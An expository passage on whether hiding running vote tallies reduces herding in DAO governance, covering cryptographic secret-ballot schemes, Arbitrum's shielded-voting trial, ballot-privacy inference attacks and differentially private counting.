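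Voting power is also highly concentrated. The ten most powerful voters held 57.86 per cent of it in Compound and 44.72 per cent in Uniswap. On average, fewer than three voters were enough to provide half the votes on a Compound proposal. If these large holders have already voted yes, a small holder who does the same may be copying them, but her vote has little or no effect on the result. She may also not vote, especially since voting in Compound can be expensive relative to her holdings.

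Low turnout gives large holders still more power. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example in which only half of all tokens vote and the other voters favour a proposal by two to one. If the large holders have 12.6 per cent of all tokens, the others cast 24.9 per cent in favour and 12.5 per cent against. The large holders can then defeat the proposal by 25.1 to 24.9 by voting against it, without changing anyone else's vote.

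Some of this concentration comes from delegation. As *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) explains, Compound's token holders can pass their voting power to someone else. If 500 holders delegate to the same person, perhaps because they trust her judgement or share her aims, she casts all their votes the same way, even though none of them has looked at a running tally. Delegation can concentrate power as much as herding does, but hiding the tally would not change that.

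Several accounts may also belong to one person. Manzano Kharman and Smyth describe a study of how 4,987 accounts voted on 577 proposals in another DAO, Dash. It found small groups of accounts with identical voting records, and accounts with nearly identical network details, a strong sign that some people were running several accounts to gain voting power. Messias and Pahari also found coalitions among voters. Accounts that vote alike may belong to friends who coordinate, investors with the same interests, or a single owner, and the voting record alone does not show which.

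Interviews can reveal motives that the records do not. According to Fábrega and colleagues, DAO participants told Sharma and other researchers that people tend to vote with influential members to protect their reputations, since others can usually see their votes. This is direct evidence of herding, though it does not show how many votes herding affects. The pressure resembles that on Victorian tenants more than an information cascade, since an influential member may announce what he wants before voting begins. Shielded voting would not remove this pressure, because it eventually reveals each vote.

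To measure how much people copy large holders, researchers would need to know how they would have voted without seeing those holders' votes. The order of votes helps a little, since nobody can copy a vote that hasn't been cast. But a small holder who votes after a large one may have decided before seeing that vote, and one who votes first may already know the large holder's views from a discussion forum.

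Late votes are just as hard to interpret. Yaish and colleagues cite Messias's finding that Compound's proposals took 1.64 days on average to reach a quorum, the minimum number of votes needed to pass. That average doesn't show why it took that long. Messias and colleagues suggested that some voters may wait so they can mimic others. Voters may also wait to see whether their votes are still needed, as in Yaish and colleagues' timing model, or may not have read the proposal yet.

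Voters who are allowed to change their votes can also use early ones to mislead others about what they believe. Manzano Kharman and Smyth warn that a large holder could publicly vote one way to move a token's price, then switch just before the poll closes and sell at a profit.

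## How can the count be kept hidden until voting ends?

Ruth, Sam and Tom, the directors of a small company, must decide whether to appoint a fourth. Ruth and Tom are in favour, and Sam is against. The simplest way for them to vote without seeing a running tally is to drop folded papers into a locked box and open it once all three have voted. They then find two yes votes and one no, without names.

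The directors have to trust whoever looks after the box not to open it early, add papers or lose it. Keeping the box on the table in full view helps. If one director doesn't vote, the others still get a result.

A sealed box can keep the count hidden while individual votes are still exposed. Blanchard, Selker and Sherman (2020), in *Boardroom Voting*, describe a university tenure vote in which one of them took part. The 22 voters could easily see their neighbours' choices, the marks showed through the folded paper, and one left-handed voter used red ink and backward ticks, which could have identified the ballot. They propose a ballot with the candidates' names along its edges. The voter folds the names out of sight and turns the paper under a cloth, and can then mark it in front of everyone without revealing her choice. They also propose standing the box on a scale, which makes it harder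 to slip in two papers at once.

Voters in different cities can't share a ballot box. A website can store their votes and show no totals until voting ends, but its operator could still watch the count or change it. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), a tutorial on electronic voting, points out that an election run inside a complete black box keeps ballots secret, but nobody can check the result. Cryptography can hide the count without relying so heavily on one operator.

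### Locking in a vote before revealing it

In *commit and reveal*, voters publish a locked version of their vote and open it after voting closes. Blanchard and colleagues mention a method that needs no computer, in which people write down a secret and cover it with black photographic tape. Online, a *hash function* replaces the tape. It turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or find another text that gives the same string.

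The three directors would vote like this:

1. Each picks a long random number, adds it to the word "yes" or "no", and publishes only the hash of the two together.
2. When all three hashes are public, voting closes.
3. Each publishes the vote and the random number. Anyone can hash them again and check that the result matches.

The random number is essential. Without it, Sam could hash "yes" and "no" himself and see which one matched Ruth's string.

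Voters don't have to rely on anyone else to keep their votes secret, but something has to enforce the deadline and stop them from replacing their hashes. A blockchain can do both. At the end, everyone can see how each director voted, so this method hides the tally during voting but doesn't keep individual ballots secret afterward.

Its weakness is that voters have to come back to open their votes. If Tom never opens his, the count is 1–1 instead of 2–1. The opened votes also form a running tally, and voters who see it can still withhold their votes, though they can't change them. Someone who still wants her side to win has little reason to withhold her vote, unless doing so would leave the poll short of its quorum. But if her side is losing, she may not want her name on it, or may not think it's worth paying a second transaction fee. A token holder with two accounts could also commit one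 to yes and the other to no, then open whichever she prefers after seeing the other votes, though she would lose the voting power in the unopened account.

The usual remedy is a deposit that voters get back when they open their votes. It has to be large enough to matter to them, which may put off people with few tokens.

### Sharing out the key

*Threshold encryption* gives the second step to several key holders instead of the voters. The key holders create a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a vote, and each holds a share of the matching private key. Ruth, Sam and Tom encrypt their votes and publish them. Each encryption uses new random numbers, so Ruth's yes and Tom's yes look different once encrypted. After voting ends, a set number of key holders must cooperate to decrypt the votes.

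A method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 shows how to split a secret in this way. Tassa and Dery (2024), in *Towards Secure Virtual Elections*, use it in their own voting system. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Draw a straight line that has height 7 at zero, such as 7 + 5x, and give the three people its heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off 7. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can reach zero at any height. (Real systems use very large numbers and keep only remainders after division by a prime. The key holders also apply their shares to the encrypted votes separately, so nobody ever has the whole key.)

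The count no longer depends on voters returning, but a key holder can prevent it by failing to supply a share of the key. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for cryptographers, could not count the votes in its own election. It used Helios, an online voting system, and had split the key so that all three members of its election committee were needed to decrypt the result. One of them had lost his share, which the association's statement called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" (relayed in Gutmann, 2025).

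Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, identifies the member who lost the key as Moti Yung. In 2002, Yung and Kiayias had warned in *Self-tallying Elections and Perfect Ballot Secrecy* that a system that needs every share cannot tolerate a single fault. NDTV reported that the association would require only two of the three shares in future.

Letting any two of three key holders decrypt the votes makes a lost key less serious but makes it easier to look at the votes early. Suppose each key holder independently has a 1 per cent chance of losing her share. The election fails 3 per cent of the time if all three must cooperate, but 0.03 per cent of the time if two are enough. Now suppose each also has a 1 per cent chance, again independently, of being willing to help others read the votes before the close. An early reading then happens once in a million elections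 if it takes all three, and about 300 times as often if it takes only two.

If the key holders decrypt the ballots as submitted, the public can see how each person voted. Some systems have an authority shuffle the encrypted ballots first, so the public sees the votes without names.

### Opening only the total

Key holders can also add up the votes while the votes are still hidden, and open only the sum. Shamir's lines make this easy. Each director draws a line whose height at zero is 1 for yes or 0 for no. Ruth uses 1 + 4x, Sam uses 7x and Tom uses 1 + 2x. Each director privately sends the line's height at 1 to the first counter, its height at 2 to the second and its height at 3 to the third. Each counter then adds up the heights she receives.

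| | Vote | First counter | Second counter | Third counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Sam | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Tom | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Sum | 2 | 15 | 28 | 41 |

The sums also lie on a line. The line rises by 13, from 15 to 28, so its height at zero is 15 − 13 = 2, which is the number of yes votes. The counters have found the total without seeing any director's vote.

*Homomorphic encryption* keeps the count hidden even though the encrypted votes are published. Multiplying the encrypted votes together gives an encrypted version of their sum, which the key holders decrypt when voting ends. Anyone can repeat the multiplication to check that no vote is missing.

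In both versions, voters have to trust that the counters or key holders will not combine their shares to open an individual ballot. Tassa and Dery assume that a majority of their counters are honest. The count still works if someone does not vote, because the sum leaves that person out.

But hiding votes makes it easier for voters to cheat. Tom could submit a 5 instead of a 1, and nobody would notice. Each voter therefore has to add a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here it shows that the vote is either 0 or 1 without revealing which. In Tassa and Dery's system, the counters run this check together on their shares.

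Only the total becomes public, but a unanimous total reveals how everyone voted. Tassa and Dery also hide the total and publish only the winners or a ranking.

Adding up the votes is harder when voters rank the options. One approach treats each possible ranking as a separate choice, but the number of rankings grows quickly, from 24 for four options to 720 for six. Bonte, Nicolas and Smart, in *Complex Elections via Threshold (Fully) Homomorphic Encryption*, report that a Helios ballot for four options is 270 kilobytes and takes 7 seconds of the voter's time, while one for six options is 4.6 megabytes and takes more than four and a half minutes.

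### The last voter's advantage

Kiayias and Yung wanted to do without trusted key holders. In their scheme, nobody can uncover a person's vote unless all the other voters work together, and anyone can compute the total once every ballot is public. Groth (2004), in *Efficient Maximal Privacy in Boardroom Voting and Anonymous Broadcast*, offered a simpler and more efficient scheme. Hao, Ryan and Zieliński published another in 2010 that takes only two rounds, and McCorry, Shahandashti and Hao (2017), in *A Smart Contract for Boardroom Voting with Maximum Voter Privacy*, ran it on the Ethereum blockchain.

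In the two-round scheme, each voter hides her vote behind a number called a mask, and the masks cancel when someone multiplies all the ballots. The arithmetic uses a fixed base g and keeps only remainders after division by a large prime.

1. Voter i picks a secret number xᵢ and publishes g to the power xᵢ.
2. She multiplies the published numbers of everyone before her in the list and divides by those of everyone after her. She raises the result to the power xᵢ, which gives her mask.
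3. She publishes her mask if she votes no, and g times her mask if she votes yes. She also adds a proof that she has done one or the other.

The masks cancel because, for each pair of voters, the product xᵢxⱼ appears with a plus sign in the exponent of the later voter's mask and a minus sign in that of the earlier voter's. The product of all the ballots is therefore g raised to the number of yes votes.

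The directors can try this with g = 2 and remainders after division by 23. (In a real vote the numbers have to be so large that nobody can work out a secret number from what its owner publishes.)

| | Secret number | Published in round one | Mask | Vote | Published ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 4 | 18 | Yes | 13 |
| Sam | 3 | 8 | 4 | No | 4 |
| Tom | 5 | 9 | 8 | Yes | 16 |

Tom, for example, multiplies Ruth's 4 by Sam's 8 to get 32, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. He raises 9 to the fifth power, which leaves 8, and doubles the 8 to 16 because he is voting yes. The three ballots multiply to 832, which leaves 4. Since 4 is 2², there are two yes votes.

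Suppose Tom has not voted yet. He can see the ballots 13 and 4, and he knows his own mask is 8. The product of all three is 416, which leaves 2, or 2¹, so he knows that the others have split one to one and that his vote will decide the result. Ruth and Sam can't work this out because they don't know his mask.

If there are only two options and Tom cares only about the result, knowing the count shouldn't change his vote, since a strategic voter already votes as if his vote will decide the result. Knowing the count does help a voter who wants to be on the winning side or has three or more options. Tom might also sell his vote if he knows it is decisive, as electors could at the end of a close Victorian poll. McCorry and colleagues note that everyone who has not yet voted can together compute the count so far, so the advantage may extend beyond the last voter.

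Tom can also block the result. If Ruth and Sam had both voted no, he could see that his side had lost and refuse to publish a ballot. His mask would then be missing from the product, and nobody else could work out the count.

In Kiayias and Yung's scheme, the organizer acts as an extra voter whose vote is always blank and is published only at the deadline, with a proof that it is blank. Until then even Tom can't compute the count, because one mask is still missing. This brings back a trusted authority, because the directors must trust the organizer to publish the blank vote on time and not to give Tom its mask beforehand.

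McCorry and colleagues add a commit-and-reveal round, in which every voter publishes a hash of their ballot before anyone publishes the ballot itself. The last voter to publish a ballot can still work out the result before the others. That voter can no longer change their vote, but can still refuse to publish the ballot.

If a voter refuses to vote, Kiayias and Yung let the remaining voters publish corrections that remove the missing voter's part from the calculation. Each remaining voter must take part, and their work grows with the number of absentees. If one of them also drops out, the group may have to start again. McCorry and colleagues prefer a deposit, which voters lose if they do not vote before the deadline. This deters Tom only if the money is worth more to him than blocking the result.

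No design can remove the problem completely. If the public could compute the total for Ruth and Sam when Tom has not voted, they could still compute it after he votes, subtract it from the full total, and find out how he voted. Kiayias and Yung use this argument to show that a scheme that keeps each vote private and lets outsiders compute the result by themselves cannot also handle a missing voter without help.

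The risk that someone blocks the vote may be acceptable on a small board, where everyone would know who did it. McCorry and colleagues designed their system for about 40 voters, which was already close to the limit of what an Ethereum block could hold at the time.

### Shielded votes on Snapshot

Many DAOs hold their polls on Snapshot, a website where voters pay no transaction fee. Since 2022 it has offered shielded voting, which uses threshold encryption from a project called Shutter. A group of key holders creates a key for the poll, and voters' browsers use it to encrypt their choices. After the poll closes, the key holders release what is needed to decrypt the votes.

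Under Arbitrum DAO's 2025 rules, delegates can see who has voted during the poll, but not their choices or the total for each option. Because each account's voting power is public, they can also see how much voting power has been cast. Knowing the voters' names lets them infer more than they could from turnout alone. If three large holders have announced on a forum that they support a proposal, and all three appear on the list of voters, delegates can guess a good part of the count.

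In the original design, everyone can see each account's vote after the poll closes, so the pressure to vote with influential members remains. Vote buyers can also check whether the accounts they paid voted as agreed.

### Arbitrum's trial

Arbitrum DAO governs a group of blockchains built on Ethereum. Most of its active voting power belongs to *delegates*, who vote on behalf of other token holders. In August 2024 Entropy, a firm that helps run the DAO's governance, asked delegates whether Snapshot votes should be shielded by default. In its proposal, *Should the DAO Default to using Shielded Voting for Snapshot Votes?*, Entropy argued that shielding could stop voters without strong opinions from joining the majority and stop those in the minority from giving up, and that it would remove the advantage of voting last. Entropy did not claim that the DAO had any of these problems.

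It also gave two reasons against hiding the count. Small delegates could no longer influence others by voting early. Well-connected delegates could still find out privately how a vote was going, while others no longer could.

| Option | Share of voting power |
|---|---|
| Shield all Snapshot votes | 20.0% |
| Shield elections only | 36.7% |
| Against | 42.6% |
| Abstain | 0.8% |

"Against" was the most popular single option, but the two options in favour had 56.7 per cent between them. Adding them together was reasonable, because anyone who supported shielding every vote presumably preferred shielding elections to shielding nothing. The poll showed how much a result can depend on the way the options divide one side. It was not itself shielded by default. A delegate replying to the later proposal, *Arbitrum DAO Delegate Code of Conduct + Formalizing the DAO's Operations*, doubted that so narrow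 a vote justified shielded elections.

In the forum discussion of the August poll, one delegate who chose "elections only" said that bandwagons, apathy and last-minute voting were particularly strong in elections, and that there was too little evidence to require shielding elsewhere. Theory gives this view some support, since elections usually have several candidates and an early count shows late voters which ones to abandon. But an early count can also help a divided majority unite behind one candidate.

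In November 2024 the DAO made shielding the default for elections on Snapshot, for a trial period. The rule excluded elections held directly on the blockchain, including those for the DAO's Security Council, because they could not yet be shielded.

Entropy published its first comparison in July 2025, in *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures*, and updated one of the figures in March 2026.

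| | Public elections | Shielded elections |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of large voters (at least 100,000 votes each) | 41 | 44 |
| Number of different voters | 28,164 | 3,520 |
| Voting power cast in the last 24 hours, July 2025 | 41.59% | 50.53% |
| Voting power cast in the last 24 hours, March 2026 | 41.59% | 51.83% |

The number of voters fell by seven eighths, but Entropy found a similar fall in the DAO's other votes, so shielding was probably not the main cause. Large voters took part about as often as before.

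Votes came later when the count was hidden. Entropy thought the fairest comparison was between two elections for the DAO's research and development collective, one public and one shielded. The share of voting power cast in the first three days fell from about 30 per cent in the public election to about 10 per cent in the shielded one. Nearly 60 per cent of the shielded vote arrived on the last day, compared with about 14 per cent if voting were spread evenly over a week. Late voting was already common when the count was public, though.

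The DAO extended the trial in July 2025 with 90.8 per cent in favour. By March 2026 Entropy had changed its mind. Its *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO Procedures to Become Living Documents* (2026) listed increased late voting, which it reported came mainly from large delegates, as an argument against shielding. Entropy also suggested that shielding suits single-seat contests better than council elections, where voters may want to see which skills the leading candidates lack. It proposed letting whoever runs each election decide whether to use shielding.

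Several delegates defended shielding in their replies. One wrote that real-time results did cause bias and hoped that organizers would use shielding more often. Another delegate, Reverie, saw no harm in making it optional and considered the late voting somewhat undesirable. The DAO approved the change on 2 April 2026, and its current election standards, in *The ArbitrumDAO's Procedures* (2026), no longer mention shielding.

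The increase in late voting is a weak reason to give up shielded voting, because late voters can't follow a hidden count the way they can follow a public one. Large delegates may have voted later because an early vote could no longer create a visible lead. They may also have been waiting for others to announce their choices on the forum or in private, which would support Entropy's worry about well-connected voters. We can't tell which from the timing alone.

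The trial also introduced a fixed weekly voting schedule at about the same time, and Entropy thought this might explain part of the shift. Its figures come from a small number of elections that differed in their candidates, seats and importance. A more serious limitation is that the figures do not measure herding. To measure it, Entropy could check whether late votes agreed with early ones less often in shielded elections than in public ones, since Snapshot eventually reveals every vote.

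One delegate asked for a further comparison as the DAO holds more shielded and unshielded elections. But under the new rule, organizers may choose shielding for the elections where they most expect a bandwagon, in which case the two groups would differ from the start. The DAO could avoid this by choosing at random which elections to shield.

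## How much does a published count reveal, and does more privacy reduce herding?

Suppose the residents' association votes on its playground by secret ballot but shows a live tally on its website. The tally is 212 yes to 190 no just before Anna votes and 213 to 190 just after. Anyone who knows when she voted can compare the two and see that she voted yes. A tally updated after every vote therefore reveals every ballot to someone who knows the order of voting, however well the website encrypts the ballots.

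Updating the score less often gives voters some privacy. If the website adds votes in batches of ten and Anna's batch splits six to four, an outsider knows only that she is 60 per cent likely to have voted with the six. If all ten vote the same way, he knows how each of them voted. Nine members of a batch can also work out the tenth member's vote by combining their own votes and subtracting them from the batch's total.

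### Stacks of unused slips

Batches protect voters less when the same people vote in several elections, even if nobody publishes a running tally. In Israel, a voter goes behind a curtain, takes a printed slip from a tray that holds a stack for each party, and puts it in an envelope that she drops into the ballot box. Ashur, Dunkelman and Talmon (2016) point out in *Breaching the Privacy of Israel's Paper Ballot Voting System* that the slips left in the tray show what earlier voters chose. If every stack starts with 300 slips and one has 280 left after 20 people have voted, all 20 chose that party.

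The parties are well placed to use this. They appoint most members of the committee at each polling station, and these members regularly go behind the curtain to check that no slips have run out. They also tell the parties when each person voted, so the parties can call supporters who have not yet come. The members could learn how people voted just by measuring the stacks of slips at intervals, for example with accurate scales.

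If a count is published every half hour, each voter is hidden among the others who voted in that half hour. At the next election, she will probably be grouped with different people. Suppose her first group voted for parties A, B and C, and her second for C and D. If she voted for the same party both times, it must have been C. When no more votes can be worked out with certainty, Ashur and colleagues' method makes the most probable guess, removes that vote from the totals and tries again.

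They simulated this with the results of 9,879 polling stations in the 2013 election. The median station had 366 voters.

| Elections observed | Votes worked out with certainty | Votes identified correctly, including guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 46% |
| 3 | 19% | 63% |
| 5 | 50% | 84% |
| 7 | 71% | 93% |

Guessing that everyone chose the most popular party at their station would have been right 38 per cent of the time.

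The method would probably do worse in practice. The simulated voters never changed party, and they arrived at a new random time in each election. Real voters sometimes switch parties, which would produce false matches, and neighbours who always vote together before work would be harder to tell apart.

A voter behind the curtain can see the same stacks, so the tray also gives her a rough running tally. Ashur and colleagues did not study whether this changes how people vote.

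### Adding noise to a running tally

Officials can protect ballots by adding a little random noise to the totals they publish. This can provide *differential privacy*, a guarantee that one person's data barely changes the probability of any published result. The parameter ε sets the strength of the guarantee. Changing one vote can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so smaller values of ε give more privacy.

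If ε is 1, the limit is a factor of 2.72. Suppose Ben knows how everyone except Anna voted and thinks she is equally likely to have voted yes or no. After seeing every published total, he can be at most 73 per cent sure of her vote.

The usual noise comes from the *Laplace distribution*, which is symmetrical around zero and makes large errors exponentially rare. Its standard deviation is √2 times its scale. If one vote can change the published numbers by at most d in total, adding noise of scale d/ε to each number gives the guarantee.

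For a single final total, d is 1, so the error has a standard deviation of only 1.4 votes when ε is 1. A running tally needs much more noise because each vote counts towards every later total. With 1,048,576 voters (2²⁰) and an update after each vote, the first vote affects more than a million totals. If officials added separate noise to each total, the standard deviation would have to be about 1.5 million votes, more than the number of voters. Smaller errors would not protect the first voters, because an observer could average them out over many totals.

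Officials could instead add noise to each vote once and publish the sum of the noisy votes. The errors accumulate as more people vote, and by the end the total error has a standard deviation of √(2 × 1,048,576), or about 1,450 votes.

In 2010, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, and independently Chan, Shi and Song, published a more accurate method of *private continual counting*. It arranges blocks of votes in a binary tree and adds noise to the total for each block. With eight voters, the blocks are the eight single votes, four pairs, two groups of four and the whole eight, so each vote belongs to only four blocks. To publish the total after seven votes, the counter sums the noisy totals for votes 1–4, 5–6 and 7.

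With 1,048,576 voters, the block size doubles 20 times, from one vote to all of them, so each vote belongs to 21 blocks. The noise on each block therefore has a scale of 21 and a standard deviation of 29.7 votes. Each total combines at most 20 blocks, so its error has a standard deviation of at most 29.7 × √20, or about 133 votes.

This protects the ballots but does little to prevent herding late in a large poll. Suppose yes has 505,000 of the first million votes, a lead of 10,000. If the number of people who have voted is public, the error in the lead is twice the error in the yes count, so its standard deviation is at most about 266. Everyone can still see that yes is well ahead. People who want to back the winner, or who stay home once the contest looks decided, will behave much as they would if they saw the exact count.

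Noise affects the first few voters more than later ones. In the committee choosing between two drugs, a lead of two was enough to start an information cascade. After ten votes in the large poll, the noisy count for one drug has a standard deviation of 42, so voters can't detect a lead of two. If each voter's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time and everyone votes by it, the better drug will be about 400 votes ahead after 1,000 votes. By then the error in the lead has a standard deviation of about 145, so the lead is fairly clear. Voters who follow it are relying on many independent votes, as they would under Banerjee's proposal to hide the first few choices.

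This works only if voters know how unreliable the early totals are. The noise may make the wrong drug appear 50 votes ahead when hardly anyone has voted, and voters who believe that lead could start herding toward it.

Differential privacy also does not hide a voter's choice when nearly everyone votes the same way. If the totals show that 95 per cent of the last 10,000 voters chose yes, an observer can guess that any one of them did. Differential privacy guarantees only that the voter's own vote added very little to the observer's evidence.

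### Can noise help people learn from one another?

Adding noise to individual votes also changes what later voters can learn from them. *Privacy-Aware Sequential Learning* (Liu and Rahimian, 2025) models people who make recommendations in turn, such as employees reporting whether a new AI tool improves their work. Each person has some private evidence and sees the earlier reports. To protect privacy, the system sometimes reverses a recommendation before publishing it, and everyone knows how often this happens.

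In the simpler version of the model, each person's signal points one way or the other, as in the drug committee. The system reverses each report with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which satisfies differential privacy. Because a noisy report is weaker evidence, people wait for a larger lead before they ignore their own signals. The table applies Liu and Rahimian's formulas to signals that are right 70 per cent of the time.

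| ε | Reports reversed | Lead that starts a cascade | Chance that the cascade is right | Average number of reports before it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0% | 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 12% | 2 | 77.9% | 3.7 |
| 1.2 | 23% | 2 | 70.5% | 3.8 |
| 1.1 | 25% | 3 | 77.2% | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 5 | 72.8% | 23.2 |

Slightly more privacy can make the group more accurate. When ε falls from 1.2 to 1.1, the reports become a little less reliable, but people wait for a lead of three instead of two, and the chance of a correct cascade rises by almost 7 percentage points. They get this benefit only if they allow for the noise. If they still followed a lead of two at ε = 1.1, they would be right only 69 per cent of the time.

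However, adding noise never improves on having none in this version. A cascade starts when the reports first outweigh one private signal, so the reports before the one that triggers it are worth at most one signal. Without noise, the triggering report adds a whole signal and the cascade starts with evidence worth two signals, but noise makes that report worth less, so the cascade starts with weaker evidence.

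Noise may still save time if it persuades more people to take part. Suppose 40 per cent of employees are willing to report without protection and 95 per cent are willing if ε is 2. Without noise, the company would have to ask about 8.6 employees on average before a cascade started. With noise, it would have to ask only 3.9, so it would decide sooner, but it would be wrong more often.

Noise helps more when evidence varies in strength. In the second version of the model, signals follow a normal distribution, so a few people have very strong evidence. The system is most likely to reverse an employee's recommendation when her evidence was close to the threshold for recommending the opposite. This rule satisfies a version of differential privacy that makes people with similar evidence hard to tell apart but gives less protection when their evidence is very different.

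Liu and Rahimian measure learning by the logarithm of the odds on the right answer, given the reports so far. The table shows how fast this logarithm grows as the number of reports, n, becomes large.

| What people can see | Growth of the log odds |
|---|---|
| Earlier recommendations without noise | √(log n) |
| Recommendations with the same ε for everyone | log n |
| Recommendations with a different ε for each person, spread evenly between 0 and 1 | n^(1/4) |
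| Everyone's private evidence | n |

To show how much these rates differ, suppose a group wants to be sure at odds of 10,000 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, which doubles the log odds. Without noise, it needs roughly the fourth power of the original number of reports. If everyone has the same ε, it needs roughly the square of that number. If ε varies between people, it needs only about 16 times as many reports.

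Noise can speed up learning. Suppose the reports so far strongly favour the AI tool, so that only an exceptionally bad experience would lead anyone to recommend against it. Without noise, almost every new report is positive whether the tool works or not, so people learn very little from it. A system that adds noise reverses some of these positive recommendations. It reverses more of them if the tool does not work, because employees' experiences then tend to be worse and closer to the point where they would have advised against it. Later employees can therefore learn whether the tool works from how often negative reports appear.

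As the evidence needed for a negative report, x, becomes more extreme, the chance of one shrinks roughly like e^(−x²) without noise but only like e^(−x) with it. Noise therefore keeps negative reports common enough to be useful for much longer.

This can't happen in the simpler version, because once a cascade has started, everyone makes the same recommendation whatever their signals. If the system reversed some of these recommendations, it would do so equally often whether or not the tool worked, so the reversals would carry no information about the tool.

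Elections could not easily use the second method. A ballot records which option a voter chose but not how strong her evidence was, so organizers would not know how often to reverse her vote. They would also have to keep the real votes for the final count and use the altered ones only in the running tally. Even with the fastest noisy version, voters learn much more slowly than a group with a shared goal and a hidden count, whose votes can all reflect private evidence.

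### Does privacy break up voting blocs?

Fábrega and colleagues conclude that privacy makes DAOs more decentralized because it reduces herding. They measure decentralization by *voting-bloc entropy*. To calculate it, they group token holders into blocs whose members' interests align across a series of votes, then measure how evenly the tokens are spread among the blocs. Someone who divides her tokens among a hundred accounts still belongs to a single bloc.

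Their theorem on herding uses the simplest form of the measure, which depends only on the largest bloc:

entropy = −log₂(largest bloc's share of the tokens)

The entropy is 0 if everyone belongs to one bloc, 1 if the largest bloc holds half the tokens and 2 if it holds a quarter.

In the theorem, herding is a threat to people's reputations. Suppose Ben gains 3 if a proposal fails and loses 3 if it passes. The result makes a difference of 6 to him, so if voting no would damage his reputation by slightly more than 6, he is better off voting yes even if his vote decides the result. Everyone under this much pressure joins the yes bloc. According to the theorem, the entropy then falls or stays the same. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, includes the corollary that private votes increase decentralization.

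The theorem has an exception because its proof assumes that herding never draws members away from the largest bloc. Suppose holders of 60 tokens out of 100 prefer no, holders of 40 prefer yes, and social pressure moves 15 tokens from no to yes. Herding reverses the result, so yes wins 55 to 45. But the largest bloc shrinks from 60 tokens to 55, so the entropy rises from 0.74 to 0.86. This matters in practice because the largest bloc in a DAO often consists of people who do not vote. If social pressure leads some of them to vote for the popular side, the entropy may rise.

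A more basic problem is that the conclusion about privacy follows from how the model defines herding. In the model, people follow others only because opposing them in public carries a penalty. If nobody can see their votes, the penalty disappears, and so does the herding. But people who follow a running tally because they trust earlier voters or like to back a winner can still do so when ballots are secret.

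The theorem is therefore an argument for ballot secrecy where people fear for their reputations, but not for tally secrecy.

Voting-bloc entropy also cannot distinguish herding from real agreement. Fábrega and colleagues tested a version based on voting records in Uniswap, a DAO that holds a preliminary vote on each proposal before the binding one. Average entropy fell from 0.78 in preliminary votes to 0.66 in binding ones. They took this as evidence that the measure works, since the preliminary vote is meant to build consensus. But entropy could have fallen because of herding, because discussion had improved the proposals, or because unpopular proposals had dropped out.

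### What an exact final count reveals

People who fear for their reputations also need to know what the final count will reveal about them. If everyone has one vote, the count reveals individual choices only in special cases, such as a unanimous result. If votes have different weights, an exact total can reveal much more. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice has 1.2 votes and everyone else has 1. The result is 1,507 for yes and 2,510.2 for no, so Alice must have voted no.

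In most DAOs, nearly everyone is in Alice's position because token holdings can run to 18 decimal places. Breckenridge and colleagues combined two methods to test how many votes an outsider could work out from the exact totals and a list of voters and their weights.

The first reveals how large holders voted. Suppose a proposal passes by 80 tokens to 20, and three of the voters hold 45, 25 and 15 tokens. The voters with 45 and 25 each hold more than the 20 tokens cast for no, so they must have voted yes. Subtracting their tokens leaves 10 for yes and 20 for no. The third voter holds more than 10 tokens, so she must have voted no.

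The second method looks for the only combination of votes that exactly matches the published totals. If three people hold 1, 1.1 and 1.3 tokens and the result is 2.3 to 1.1, the person with 1.1 must have voted no. Each extra voter doubles the number of combinations, but a faster search makes the method practical for up to about 45 voters. Removing the large holders first often brings a vote with more voters within this limit.

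Breckenridge and colleagues tried to infer individual votes on 3,844 proposals from 31 DAOs as if only the totals had been published. DAOs usually publish individual votes, so they could check their answers. They identified at least one person's vote with certainty in 81 per cent of proposals, and everyone's in 29 per cent. Among the 878 proposals with 45 or fewer voters, they recovered every vote in 791. They couldn't do so in the other 87 only because people with identical holdings had voted differently.

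In the proposals where they could identify anyone, they recovered 42 per cent of the ballots on average, but those ballots carried 85 per cent of the voting weight. Large holders are the easiest to identify, especially in one-sided votes. When the winning margin was above 90 per cent, the first method exposed 88 per cent of the voting weight in Arbitrum, compared with 38 per cent in Aavegotchi, a DAO for an online game. Arbitrum has about ten times as many voters, but its voting power is more concentrated.

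A DAO could therefore hide every ballot permanently and still expose many of its voters by publishing an exact count. In a small DAO, a holder afraid to oppose an influential member would have almost as much reason to be afraid as if the ballots were public.

### Noise, bribes and large holders

Breckenridge and colleagues focus mainly on people who buy votes. They put the market for votes in Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, at more than $250 million. They also report that LobbyFi, a service for buying votes, controls 8 to 14 per cent of the votes on major Arbitrum proposals.

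*B-privacy* is the smallest total bribe that would give a briber a chosen probability of getting the result he wants. The definition assumes that voters cannot prove how they voted, so the briber has to judge from the published result whether to pay. The less the result reveals about individual votes, the more he has to offer.

Suppose it is worth 10 to Ben for a proposal to fail, and his vote has a 5 per cent chance of deciding the result, so voting yes loses him 0.5 on average. If the briber can see his vote, a bribe slightly above 0.5 is enough. Now suppose the briber sees only a total, and the best available payment rule makes Ben 20 percentage points more likely to be paid if he votes yes. The bribe then has to be above 2.5, because 20 per cent of 2.5 is 0.5.

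To make bribes more expensive, Breckenridge and colleagues propose publishing the correct winner with a noisy total. They add Laplace noise, which 95 per cent of the time changes the total by no more than 10 per cent of all the voting weight. The scheme does not satisfy differential privacy, because naming the correct winner can reveal with certainty how someone voted. For example, if one person holds most of the tokens, the winner is always the option she chose.

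Their formula shows why noise protects small holders much better than large ones. The table assumes the voter has almost no chance of deciding the result.

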